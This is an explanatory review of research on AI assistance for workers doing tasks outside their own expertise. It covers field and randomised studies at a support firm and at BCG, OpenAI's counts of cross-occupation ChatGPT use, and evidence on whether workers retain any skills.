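# Productivity gains from AI assistance for workers using tools outside their own expertise

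## What counts as working outside one's expertise

A manager gives a marketer a file of customer records and asks her which customers are likely to cancel. Her own work is campaigns and copy, so until recently she would have sent the file to a data analyst and waited. Now she can give it to an AI system built on a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to produce prose and computer code), ask the question in ordinary English, and get working code, charts and a written interpretation within minutes. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives nearly the same example, but with a salesperson.

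Researchers have begun to measure what workers gain from using AI outside their expertise. They time the work, grade it, and ask whether the worker could have done it at all without help. It is harder to measure how much of that gain is lost later, when someone has to check or repair the work.

The analyst in this example is a *specialist*, a worker whose regular job includes the task. The marketer is an *outsider*, a competent worker attempting a task that belongs to another occupation or specialty. Both words describe a relation between a person and a task, so the analyst becomes the outsider when he tries to write the advertising copy. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists the same data-science task and defined each person's expertise relative to it.

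In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) distinguish adjacent outsiders, who come from a neighbouring occupation, from distant outsiders, whose work has little to do with the task. They call the gap between what the worker knows and what the task requires *knowledge distance*, and they found that AI bridged short distances better than long ones.

### Beginners are not outsiders

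A good deal of evidence shows that AI helps junior people, but the marketer is not a junior analyst. The two are easy to confuse because both know less than an experienced analyst, though the junior analyst is learning the occupation and the marketer is only using part of it.

The main study of beginners, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large American company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small-business owners by chat. The company gave some of them an assistant, mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. It ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and its developer had trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The assistant suggested replies in real time and linked to internal documentation,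 and agents could ignore it.

Only two trainers were available to introduce the tool, so agents got access at different times. The researchers could therefore compare the change in output among agents who had gained access with the change over the same months among agents who had not. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15 percent. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, and the least skilled fifth gained 36 percent. Agents with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months in the job. The most skilled fifth had no measurable gain in problems resolved per hour, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also contains evidence that the technology can disrupt the routines of top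 agents.

The study is weaker because managers chose who got the AI first. Under *random assignment*, chance alone decides who gets the AI, so the groups are alike on average and researchers can credit a later difference to the AI. The company did randomise a pilot of about 50 workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar effects there, though they had no data on which workers were in its control group.

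The most likely explanation for the pattern is that the newest agents picked up the best agents' habits through the assistant. After the rollout, the less skilled agents began to write more like the skilled ones. Some of the improvement seems to have lasted. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, although outages were rare and these estimates are noisy.

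This evidence does not settle how much AI would help the marketer. The support agents did their own job every day, their managers reviewed their work with them weekly, and customers showed them within minutes whether an answer had helped. The tool had learned from the best practitioners of that job in the same firm. The marketer may analyse a dataset twice a year with a general-purpose system, under a manager who is no analyst either, and she gets no similar feedback when a statistical result is wrong. But she also has advantages a beginner lacks, such as years of knowledge about the customers in the dataset, so her gain could be larger or smaller than the novice's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against generalising beyond one tool, one firm and one occupation.

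### The worker's limit and the AI's limit

The marketer's analysis can fail because she does not know enough to ask for the right thing or notice a bad answer, or because the AI cannot do the task, whoever is asking. An experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) isolates the second cause, because the consultants were doing their own kind of work.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (working paper September 2023, journal publication 2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with that version and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. The other consultants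 had to decide which of a company's brands had the most room to grow, using a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but remarks in the interview notes changed the answer.

| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
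| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: share with the correct answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, the AI groups together completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders scored about 32 percent higher. On the brand case, they also worked faster but were wrong more often. The prompting introduction seems to have increased their errors further, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even among wrong recommendations.

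Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary of AI ability a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks can look equally hard to a person when the AI can do only one of them, and nothing in its output shows which. The brand case is a single task that the researchers designed to be beyond the AI's ability, so it cannot show how often workers meet such tasks. It does show that people can follow the AI to a wrong answer on work they know. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) attributes the failure to over-reliance rather than ignorance of the task, which fits the finding that 84.5 percent of unassisted consultants got it right. The marketer has less knowledge with which to catch an error. If the AI misreads her customer file, the task may be beyond both her expertise and the AI's ability.

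These results also show why the units matter. A *percentage point* is the plain difference between two percentages. The share of correct answers on the brand case fell from 84.5 percent to an average of about 65 percent, which is 19 percentage points, or a relative fall of about 23 percent. (The paper's abstract has "19%" where its text has 19 percentage points.)

Percentage gains on a rating scale are even harder to interpret, because they depend on the baseline score. Human graders gave the unassisted shoe projects 4.4 on average, and the groups with AI scored 1.3 to 1.5 points higher, a gain of 30 to 34 percent. When GPT-4 did the grading, the gain in points was nearly as large, but it amounted to only 17 to 19 percent because GPT-4 had given the unassisted work 7.1.

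Researchers often avoid this problem by measuring gains in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. The unassisted consultants' quality scores had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so a gain of 1.3 points is nearly three standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

### What a study can compare

To test whether AI lets marketers analyse data, a researcher can randomly assign marketers to attempt the same analysis with or without it. The difference between the groups' results measures the effect of AI on people working outside their expertise. This comparison doesn't show whether the analysis is good, because a marketer who would have produced almost nothing alone can improve enormously with AI and still produce poor work.

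The *specialist benchmark* is specialists' average performance on a task. Comparing an outsider's performance with it indicates whether a manager could reasonably give her the job. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment, because nobody can randomly assign people to be data analysts, and the benchmark depends on which specialists took part and what tools they had. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues compared consultants using GPT-4 with 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI. That is a fair test of whether outsiders reach the old professional standard, but a firm deciding today who should do the work could give AI to both groups.

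Researchers leave out the comparison with the AI alone more often than any other, though it shows whether the outsider adds anything. If the AI scores as well without the marketer as with her, she only delivered the analysis, and the firm might do better to automate the task or put its effort into checking. Wiles and colleagues addressed this by designing tasks that GPT-4 got wrong on its own, so a consultant who got one right had contributed something.

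In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish *human augmentation*, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, a statistical summary of 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70 percent of unassisted people. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever was better, the person or the AI alone.

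A study can therefore report a real and sizeable gain from AI even when the AI would have done better without the person. The averages cover very different tasks and are not specifically about outsiders, and individual results vary widely around them. However, one exploratory finding in *AutoAnalysis* is that people gained more from AI when the AI alone was stronger than the person alone, which will often be the case for outsiders.

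### Gross gain and net gain

These comparisons usually stop when the worker hands in the result. The *gross gain* is the improvement in time or quality at that point. The *net gain* is the gross gain minus the time and money spent checking and repairing the work and the harm from uncaught errors, whether these fall on the worker or on someone else (a later section turns this into a formula).

The last phrase matters because the extra work or harm often falls on someone else. The marketer saves two days, but an analyst may then spend an afternoon working out what her code does, or the company may send discounts to the wrong customers and never learn why the campaign failed. A study that timed only the marketer would count two days saved in each of these cases.

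The BCG brand case shows how much the two measures can differ. With AI, the consultants finished 18 to 30 percent sooner and graders rated their recommendations more coherent, so the gross gain was positive. But the share of wrong recommendations rose from about 15 percent to between 29 and 40 percent, and a client who invests in the wrong brand loses far more than the seven to eleven minutes the consultant saved. This risk is greater when an outsider does the work, because outsiders are less able than specialists to check it.

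### The age of the evidence

The customer-support assistant ran on GPT-3, and the BCG consultants used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023. Many of the experiments on outsiders, including the one Wiles and colleagues ran in March and April 2024, used models from that year. These were mostly chat systems, in which the worker asked a question, read the answer, and copied the useful parts into her own document. Current systems are far stronger, and many work as *agents*, which carry out a sequence of steps themselves, such as cleaning the data, writing and running the code, and drafting the presentation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

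Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected the boundary of what AI can do to move, and wrote that any given task may become possible for AI when a new model appears. Failures in the older experiments are therefore poor evidence of what AI cannot do now, and the measured gains may also be out of date.

The boundary between work inside and outside one's expertise still exists. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI systems on the ordinary work of their research organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards they apply to people. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to those two, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

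## How often workers use AI for other occupations' tasks

Workers often use AI for other occupations' tasks. The main evidence comes from OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, where the economists Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages in *Work at the Frontier*. *Cross-occupation use*, meaning the use of AI for a task historically associated with an occupation other than the user's, made up 16.8 percent of all the messages and 43.5 percent of those about work specific to some occupation.

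### How OpenAI sorted the messages

Chats rarely show what the user does for a living, so Chin and Richmond used data from ChatGPT Business, a workplace subscription whose users can give their department and role when they sign up. They kept users in the United States whose answer fitted exactly one of eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales. They took a random sample of work-related messages from these people's individual ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT classified the messages, so no researcher read them.

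The model then matched each message to a work activity in O*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's database of occupations, which breaks jobs down into detailed activities and groups these under broader ones. It read each message together with up to nine earlier ones from the same conversation and chose one broad activity. It then chose one detailed activity, either from that broad activity or from the five closest to it in meaning. When a message touched on several tasks, only the main one counted.

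Chin and Richmond then sorted the messages into three categories. A message was *generic* if its activity resembled work that O*NET links to most of the occupation groups. This category includes writing emails and scheduling meetings, plus a few activities the researchers added by hand, such as editing written materials. A remaining message was *within-occupation* if O*NET lists its activity, or one close in meaning, for the user's own occupation. The rest were *cross-occupation*.

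To decide which activities counted as close, the researchers converted each activity's title into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as the meanings get closer, and set the cutoff at 0.80.

Suppose a marketer asks ChatGPT why a form on her website has stopped working. The model might label this "Troubleshoot issues with computer applications or systems", a non-generic activity that O*NET associates with engineering. Her message then counts as cross-occupation unless an activity on the marketing list scores at least 0.80 against that one. A higher cutoff would make more messages count as cross-occupation, so the result depends partly on a judgment about where an occupation ends. Chin and Richmond also left out messages about work specific to occupations outside their eight groups,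 such as healthcare, so neither percentage includes a designer's question about nursing.

### One count, two percentages

Of every 1,000 messages, about 615 were generic, 218 were within-occupation and 168 were cross-occupation (the counts add up to 1,001 because of rounding). Cross-occupation messages made up 16.8 percent of all messages and 43.5 percent of the 386 that were not generic.

The lower figure is the share of work-related ChatGPT use that involves another occupation's tasks. The higher figure is the share among occupation-specific messages only. Those make up 38.5 percent of the messages, so OpenAI's statement that nearly half of occupation-specific use crosses job boundaries refers to nearly half of that 38.5 percent. Neither figure is a share of working hours.

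The cross-occupation share for individual occupations also depends on whether generic messages are counted. Excluding them, the share was 77 percent in customer experience, 75 percent in design, 69 percent in human resources, 56 percent in legal work, 53 percent in marketing, and below half in the other three groups, with a low of 28 percent. Cross-occupation messages made up only 11 to 30 percent of all messages, and the rest were generic or about the user's own field.

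### Which tasks travel

Marketing and engineering tasks spread furthest. Marketing tasks made up 8.9 percent of the messages from workers in other fields, and engineering tasks 7.4 percent, but design tasks made up only 1.7 percent. Designers, on the other hand, took in more outside work than anyone else, at 35.2 percent of all their messages. (This is above the 30 percent maximum just given, probably because Chin and Richmond here assigned each activity to the one occupation it fits best, even when it also belongs to the user's own.)

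Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven groups of workers outside finance, and troubleshooting computer applications was among the three most common engineering tasks in all seven groups outside engineering. When people outside marketing asked about marketing, a quarter of their messages were about promotional materials, such as ads, flyers and social media posts.

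Some of this use hardly looks like crossover. Creating marketing materials had its largest share among designers, many of whom make ads and flyers as part of their job. Among marketers' messages that matched customer-experience work, 70.8 percent were about discussing goods or services with customers, which most marketers would consider part of marketing. These workers are at most adjacent outsiders, in the previous section's terms. Engineering tasks, which made up 20 to 22 percent of non-generic messages from customer-experience and finance workers, are probably further from those workers' own knowledge.

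Crossover was slightly more common in smaller workspaces. Among the middle half of users by message volume, it made up 18.9 percent of messages in workspaces with two to five seats (paid accounts) and 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations turn to AI because they have no specialist to hand the task to. That is plausible, but such a small difference is weak support for it. Chin and Richmond did not adjust for occupation or industry, a firm may buy fewer seats than it has employees, and the heaviest quarter of users showed no steady trend.

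### Which new tasks workers keep

OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a follow-up that September, reported that cross-occupation tasks can become a regular part of how people use AI. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million messages from April to July 2026 and tracked about 6,200 workers over those months, according to *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026).

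Among the tracked workers, cross-occupation tasks they had already tried made up 13.1 percent of AI activity at work in April, 20.5 percent in May, 24.0 percent in June and 25.9 percent in July. Some of that rise is probably built into the measure, because a task counts as tried from its first use onward. Each worker's list of tried tasks can only grow, so its share of activity would tend to rise even if nobody's habits changed. Another Chinese report, 东方财富网's *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026), seems to have dropped the condition "already tried", so it presents the same numbers as a near-doubling of all cross-occupation work.

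Workers who had used AI for a particular task from another occupation in one month had a 23.6 percent chance of using it for that task the next month, compared with 8.4 percent for similar workers who had not. Colleagues' use of AI made little difference. Where someone in a workplace had already used AI for a given outside task, 3.1 percent of the others did so the next month, compared with 2.5 percent elsewhere.

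The chance that a first-time user came back the next month varied greatly by task:

| Cross-occupation task | Used again the next month |
|---|---|
| Communicating with customers | 54.1% |
| Writing advertising or promotional copy | 44.2% |
| Creating marketing materials | 37.3% |
| Explaining financial information to customers | 15.0% |
| Presenting business information | 14.9% |
| Legal research | 9.9% |

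财联社 attributes the difference to risk, since a mistake in a marketing email does less harm than a mistake about the law. A simpler explanation could be that most people write to customers every week but need legal research a few times a year. A low figure could also mean that the AI's answer wasn't useful.

When people worked outside their own field, their prompts were about 20 characters shorter on average, included examples and background more often, and were slightly more likely to ask the AI to check something. They asked for explanations or instructions less often. OpenAI's researchers describe this as borrowing expertise, and these users do seem to want the task done rather than to learn how to do it. If so, there is little reason to expect much *retention*, meaning what a worker can still do after the AI is taken away. The extra requests for checking are a mildly good sign, but an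 outsider who asks the AI to check its own work still has no specialist's opinion.

### How far to trust the count

All of these figures count attempts. Chin and Richmond state that they did not observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was, how much time it saved, whether the user could have managed without AI, or whether a specialist reviewed the result. Their figures therefore cannot be used to estimate gross or net gains. Counting messages also gives more weight to tasks that users find difficult. A designer who sends twenty messages about a script that never works adds twenty to the crossover total, while an engineer who gets a working script from one message adds one to the within-occupation total.

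The data also cannot distinguish tasks workers have newly taken on from those they already did. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that some of these tasks may be duties people already had. A salesperson who has always analysed her own customer data looks the same in the messages as one who began last month, and interviews inside firms are a better way to tell them apart. Yet OpenAI's summary attributes a substantial part of work-related use to "users expanding their role". That claim goes beyond the evidence, and OpenAI benefits if employers believe it.

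Outside researchers have some of the data they need to check the crossover figures. Alongside *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), OpenAI released data in October on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. Researchers would also need to match those activities to users' occupations.

Gaps in O*NET are another source of error. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET. A classifier has to give a missing task the nearest available label, and if that label belongs to another occupation, ordinary work is counted as crossover.

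Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) make a more general criticism in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in August. They asked workers directly instead of reading their chats, using a national online survey of about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. O*NET has more than 2,000 detailed activities, too many for a questionnaire, so they showed each worker the ten most important ones for that worker's occupation. Workers ticked the activities that were part of their job, then those for which they regularly used AI.

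Bick and colleagues compared the survey answers with earlier classifications of chats with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46 to 61 percent of AI use in the chat data, compared with 22 percent in the survey. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations were labeled "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. They argue that most editing is part of a more specific task, such as drafting a legal document, and that a classifier without information about the user's occupation defaults to the generic label.

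They did not examine *Work at the Frontier*, and Chin and Richmond did know their users' occupations. But as Chin and Richmond describe their method, the occupation enters only when they draw the boundary, after the model has labelled the message, so the problem probably remains. The effect on the two percentages depends on where the mislabelled messages belong. Suppose that 100 of the 615 generic messages in every 1,000 were really about a specific occupation:

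| Where the 100 messages belong | Crossover as a share of all messages | Crossover as a share of non-generic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, as OpenAI sorted them | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| All in the user's own occupation | 16.8% | 34.6% |
| Divided like the other non-generic messages | 21.2% | 43.5% |
| All in other occupations | 26.8% | 55.1% |

Correcting this error could not lower the 16.8 percent figure, but it could move the 43.5 percent figure in either direction. The legal document example suggests the higher figure would fall, because the person editing a contract is usually a lawyer. That figure, which made the headlines, is therefore less certain than the lower one.

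The survey cannot provide a better estimate of how often workers use AI for other occupations' tasks, because it covered only tasks from respondents' own occupations. Unlike chat logs, though, it includes people who do not use AI. In Bick and colleagues' data, at most 70 percent of the workers who do a given task used AI for it, and for most tasks fewer than half did. AI use also varied more with the person than with the task. Differences between tasks explained about 11 percent of the variation in who used AI for what, and adding differences between individuals raised that to 44 percent. So a minority of enthusiasts could be sending a large share of the cross-occupation messages.

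Like OpenAI's data, data from the AI company Perplexity suggest that people often use AI for work outside their own occupation. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied two Perplexity products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent. AiNews reports that 59 percent of requests to Computer fell outside the user's main occupational cluster, compared with 50 percent for Search. These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, because the researchers inferred each user's occupation and drew its boundaries differently. The data also come from the company that sells both products, and users chose which one to use. The nine-point gap may mean that agents lead people further from their own field, or that people save the agent for work they could not do themselves.

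## Consultants doing data science

Chat logs show what people attempt with AI but not how well they do it. Wiles and colleagues measured performance in a trial at BCG in March and April 2024. They gave management consultants data-science problems, let half of them use ChatGPT, and scored the answers against those of BCG data scientists. BCG would normally have assigned such work to a data scientist, according to *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, the revised account of the trial by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues. The earlier and revised versions agree on how much ChatGPT helped, but not on whether it made the consultants as good as the data scientists.

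### Who took part

The researchers emailed all of BCG's consultants and randomly assigned 986 of those who registered to two equal groups. They balanced the groups on gender, location, role, degree, coding skill and experience using ChatGPT for code. Only 573 people started the experiment, and 487 finished it.

Everyone first took a lesson of about 20 minutes. One group practised writing prompts for technical problems and then used the business version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and could analyse data. The control group practised searching Google, Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers) and Khan Academy (a site with free lessons), and had to work without generative AI. The trial therefore compares ChatGPT with the help a resourceful consultant already had, which is a harder test than a comparison with no help.

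The consultants were working outside their expertise, but many had related skills. More than 60 percent had never coded or knew only the basics, while about 28 percent wrote code at work. Most knew how to clean data in no-code programs. In its own account of the trial, BCG considers this knowledge critical because it meant the consultants knew roughly what a correct result should look like.

The specialist benchmark comes from 44 data scientists who volunteered and worked without AI. Not all of them seem to have done every task. The statistical comparison for coding covers 331 people, 300 of them consultants, which leaves 31 data scientists. The same subtraction gives 27 for statistics and 44 for prediction.

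Economists at OpenAI helped design the tasks. Wiles, an academic at Boston University, was a paid consultant to BCG during the trial, and her seven co-authors worked for BCG or OpenAI.

### Three tasks GPT-4 could not solve alone

Each consultant received two of the three tasks, chosen at random, and had up to 90 minutes for each.

In the coding task, consultants received two messy files about customers, orders and products. They had to write Python code to clean and combine the files and find the five customers with the highest average cost in a certain period. The instructions explained how to treat missing, junk and duplicate entries, because the researchers wanted to test whether people could write the code, separately from whether they knew how to clean data.

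In the statistics task, consultants answered questions about machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions. They had to correct ChatGPT's flawed plan for predicting whether a couple would take out a mortgage, interpret plots of a model's errors, and calculate probabilities in a story about a missing delivery truck.

The prediction task was the most open-ended. Consultants received historical results of international football matches and had to choose their own method for scoring how predictable each match was. They also had to name the most surprising match.

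The designers chose problems that GPT-4 got wrong on its own. They also told consultants doing the statistics task not to paste the exact question into ChatGPT or send it images (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton*), restrictions that someone at work would not face.

### How close the consultants came

On the coding and statistics tasks, a score of zero is the data scientists' average, and a score of −100 means no credit. A consultant who scored −14 therefore earned 86 percent of the data scientists' average.

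The prediction task had no single right answer, so the researchers compared each consultant's match scores with every data scientist's and recorded the average difference from the closest set. An error of zero means the consultant's scores were identical to one data scientist's. Since two data scientists could also reasonably disagree, part of a consultant's error may reflect a different but valid method.

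| Outcome | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the benchmark, control group | 63 points below | 32 points below | error of 0.43 |
| Distance from the benchmark, ChatGPT group | 14 points below | 12 points below | error of 0.26 |
| Submitted an answer, control group | 78% | 85% | 87% |
| Submitted an answer, ChatGPT group | 85% | 91% | 89% |
| Minutes spent, control group | 78 | 63 | 68 |
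| Minutes spent, ChatGPT group | 70 | 66 | 54 |

ChatGPT helped most with coding. BCG reports that consultants without it often got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first few fields. The control group fell 82 points short on merging and filtering the data, the last part of the task, while the ChatGPT group fell only about 8 points short. The ChatGPT group did worst on missing and duplicate entries, falling about 20 points short even though the instructions explained how to handle them.

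These scores give credit for each correct step. Only five of the 167 ChatGPT users who submitted the coding task reached the correct final answer, a list of five customers, and none of the 133 people in the control group did. Wiles and colleagues had planned to grade the final answer but switched to counting correct steps because so few people got it right. The switch is reasonable, since a test that nearly everyone fails cannot show much difference between groups, but a manager who asked for this list would need the final answer to be correct. The researchers do not report how many data scientists got it right, and they may also have struggled to finish in 90 minutes.

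Counting steps also makes it harder to tell what the consultants contributed. GPT-4 got the final answer wrong on its own, but it may have got many of the ten steps right. Without a step score for GPT-4 alone, it is unclear how much of the 49-point improvement depended on the consultants.

In the statistics task, ChatGPT helped most with finding the errors in the flawed plan, where the shortfall shrank from 42 points to about 3. It shrank from 38 to 19 on questions about plots and other images, and from 22 to 15 on probability. The ban on sending images to ChatGPT may have limited the gain on plots.

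The prediction results are more mixed. BCG explains that ChatGPT tended to misunderstand the goal when users pasted in the whole task at once, and that they were more likely to be misled than the control group. Yet their average error was lower than the control group's, and they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose a machine-learning method and apply it correctly. So the average may hide some people who did worse because they used ChatGPT.

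ChatGPT had smaller effects on speed and completion than on quality. Among people who submitted an answer, its users saved about 14 minutes on prediction and 9 on coding, but no time on statistics. The control group spent an average of 78 of the 90 minutes allowed on coding, so many probably ran out of time, and the limit may hide part of the saving. BCG reports that ChatGPT users finished the coding task about 10 percent faster than the data scientists. Chance could plausibly explain the small differences in how many people submitted an answer.

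### What prior coding experience added

Consultants who could already code did better with ChatGPT than those who could not, even on the statistics task, which involved no coding. The table gives each group's distance below the benchmark, without and then with ChatGPT. (The figures for the two less experienced groups follow from the researchers' regression estimates. For prediction, they are errors multiplied by 100.)

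| Coding experience before the trial | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71, then 16 | 45, then 14 | 43, then 34 |
| Basics only | 64, then 22 | 35, then 18 | 43, then 28 |
| Competent | 56, then 5 | 21, then 5 | 47, then 20 |

Consultants who had never coded gained the most from ChatGPT on coding and statistics because they started from the lowest level. One of them told BCG, "I've become a coder now and I don't know how to code". With ChatGPT, these consultants scored slightly higher than colleagues who knew the basics, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

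The pattern reversed on the prediction task. Competent coders improved by 27 points, while people who had never coded improved by only 9, a gain that could be due to chance. ChatGPT could give anyone working code, but choosing a sensible way to measure predictability seems to have required knowledge that most of the novices lacked. This fits the idea that AI helps people more when a task is close to what they already know, although the difference between the two gains is also uncertain.

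BCG attributes the coders' advantage to an "engineering mindset", the habit of breaking a problem into parts that one can check and correct. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, and people who can code may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

### Did they match the specialists?

In the earlier version, Wiles and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT users performed "just as well as the data scientists on the coding task". In the revision, they leave that claim out of the introduction and state in the abstract that they can reject the hypothesis that ChatGPT users did as well as expert data scientists. The revised paper has appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to 山下 (2026) in *AIでドーピングしたコンサルの実力は 使わない人材との能力差、BCG約500人で検証 Nature系列誌*.

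In the revised version, the estimated benefit of ChatGPT for prediction is 17 points, down from 18 in the earlier abstract, and the other two estimates are still 49 and 20 points. But the researchers changed their conclusion about the comparison with specialists.

The earlier claim relied on a weak inference. ChatGPT users scored 14 points below the data scientists on coding, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from about 30 points below to 2 points above. The researchers treated the two groups as equal because that range just includes zero. But the range also includes a gap of about 30 points, and it is wide partly because few data scientists did the task. If the groups were equal, a gap as large as the one observed would appear less than one time in ten. On statistics and prediction, the researchers rejected equality even in the earlier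 version.

The revised conclusion therefore also fits the earlier numbers better. ChatGPT brought outsiders much closer to the specialists' performance, but on average the outsiders still did worse.

The revised version keeps one claim of equality, that ChatGPT users with some coding skill did just as well as the data scientists on coding and statistics. They were 5 points below the data scientists on each. There were only about 50 of these users per task, so the result is better evidence that the gap was small than that it was zero.

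The paper's wording also became more cautious. The earlier version described the consultants as "reskilling", which usually means preparing for a different job, while the revised version used "upskilling", which means adding skills that help in the current job. BCG's 2024 article was much bolder, answering "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether generative AI could help employees with work beyond their current abilities.

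### What remained without ChatGPT

After the tasks, both groups answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. One was about filtering rows in Python, another was about the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses, and the rest were about machine learning. The ChatGPT group did no better overall. It scored 5 percentage points higher on one question, 7.5 points lower on another and about the same on the other three. Chance could explain all of these differences.

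The earlier version overstated this result too. Its introduction said that ChatGPT users "are not able to answer technical questions" without the tool, but on four of the five questions 73 to 91 percent of the control group answered correctly, and ChatGPT users did about as well. The study found that ChatGPT users learned no more than people who worked with Google and Stack Overflow. BCG adds that people who had done the coding task scored the same on the test as people who had not, which suggests that nobody learned much from the task.

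Learning was difficult in this setting because consultants had at most 90 minutes for each task and did not know that a test would follow. The test had only five short questions, so it could have missed a small improvement. The revised version therefore reports "no evidence" of lasting knowledge, whereas the earlier one said that people retained little or none.

A later experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), found that part of the benefit can remain. The researchers sent 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. Participants had to study several sources of information, diagnose the problem and write a reply proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model than the one used at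 BCG.

The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among participants who had completed less than half of a degree or other course after secondary school, and by 0.83 among those with more education. The gap between the groups shrank from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14.

Then, without AI, everyone answered questions about the root cause of the problem and the details of the case. Less-educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. More-educated people gained less, and their gain could be due to chance, but they still outscored the less-educated AI users by 0.20 standard deviations.

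The study by Cruces and colleagues differs from the BCG trial mainly in what the tests measured. Cruces and colleagues asked participants about the case they had just worked on, so someone who had read the assistant's diagnosis could remember it without being any better at diagnosing the next problem. The BCG consultants answered general questions that required knowledge they could apply elsewhere. Cruces and colleagues do not present their follow-up as a general test of whether people gained skills.

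The tasks and incentives differed as well. The Argentine problem took about 20 minutes and required no specialist knowledge, so participants could follow the AI's reasoning, whereas consultants with no background in machine learning often could not. The Argentine participants also knew that their pay depended partly on the follow-up questions, which gave them a reason to concentrate. They differed from one another in education, not occupation, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people working outside their expertise.

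Heavy users of the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they put in much effort themselves, but they did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the task. Participants were not randomly assigned to work hard, so the more diligent ones may already have been better at such problems.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks including arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. They had to keep solving problems by themselves, which is a more demanding test than recalling a case.

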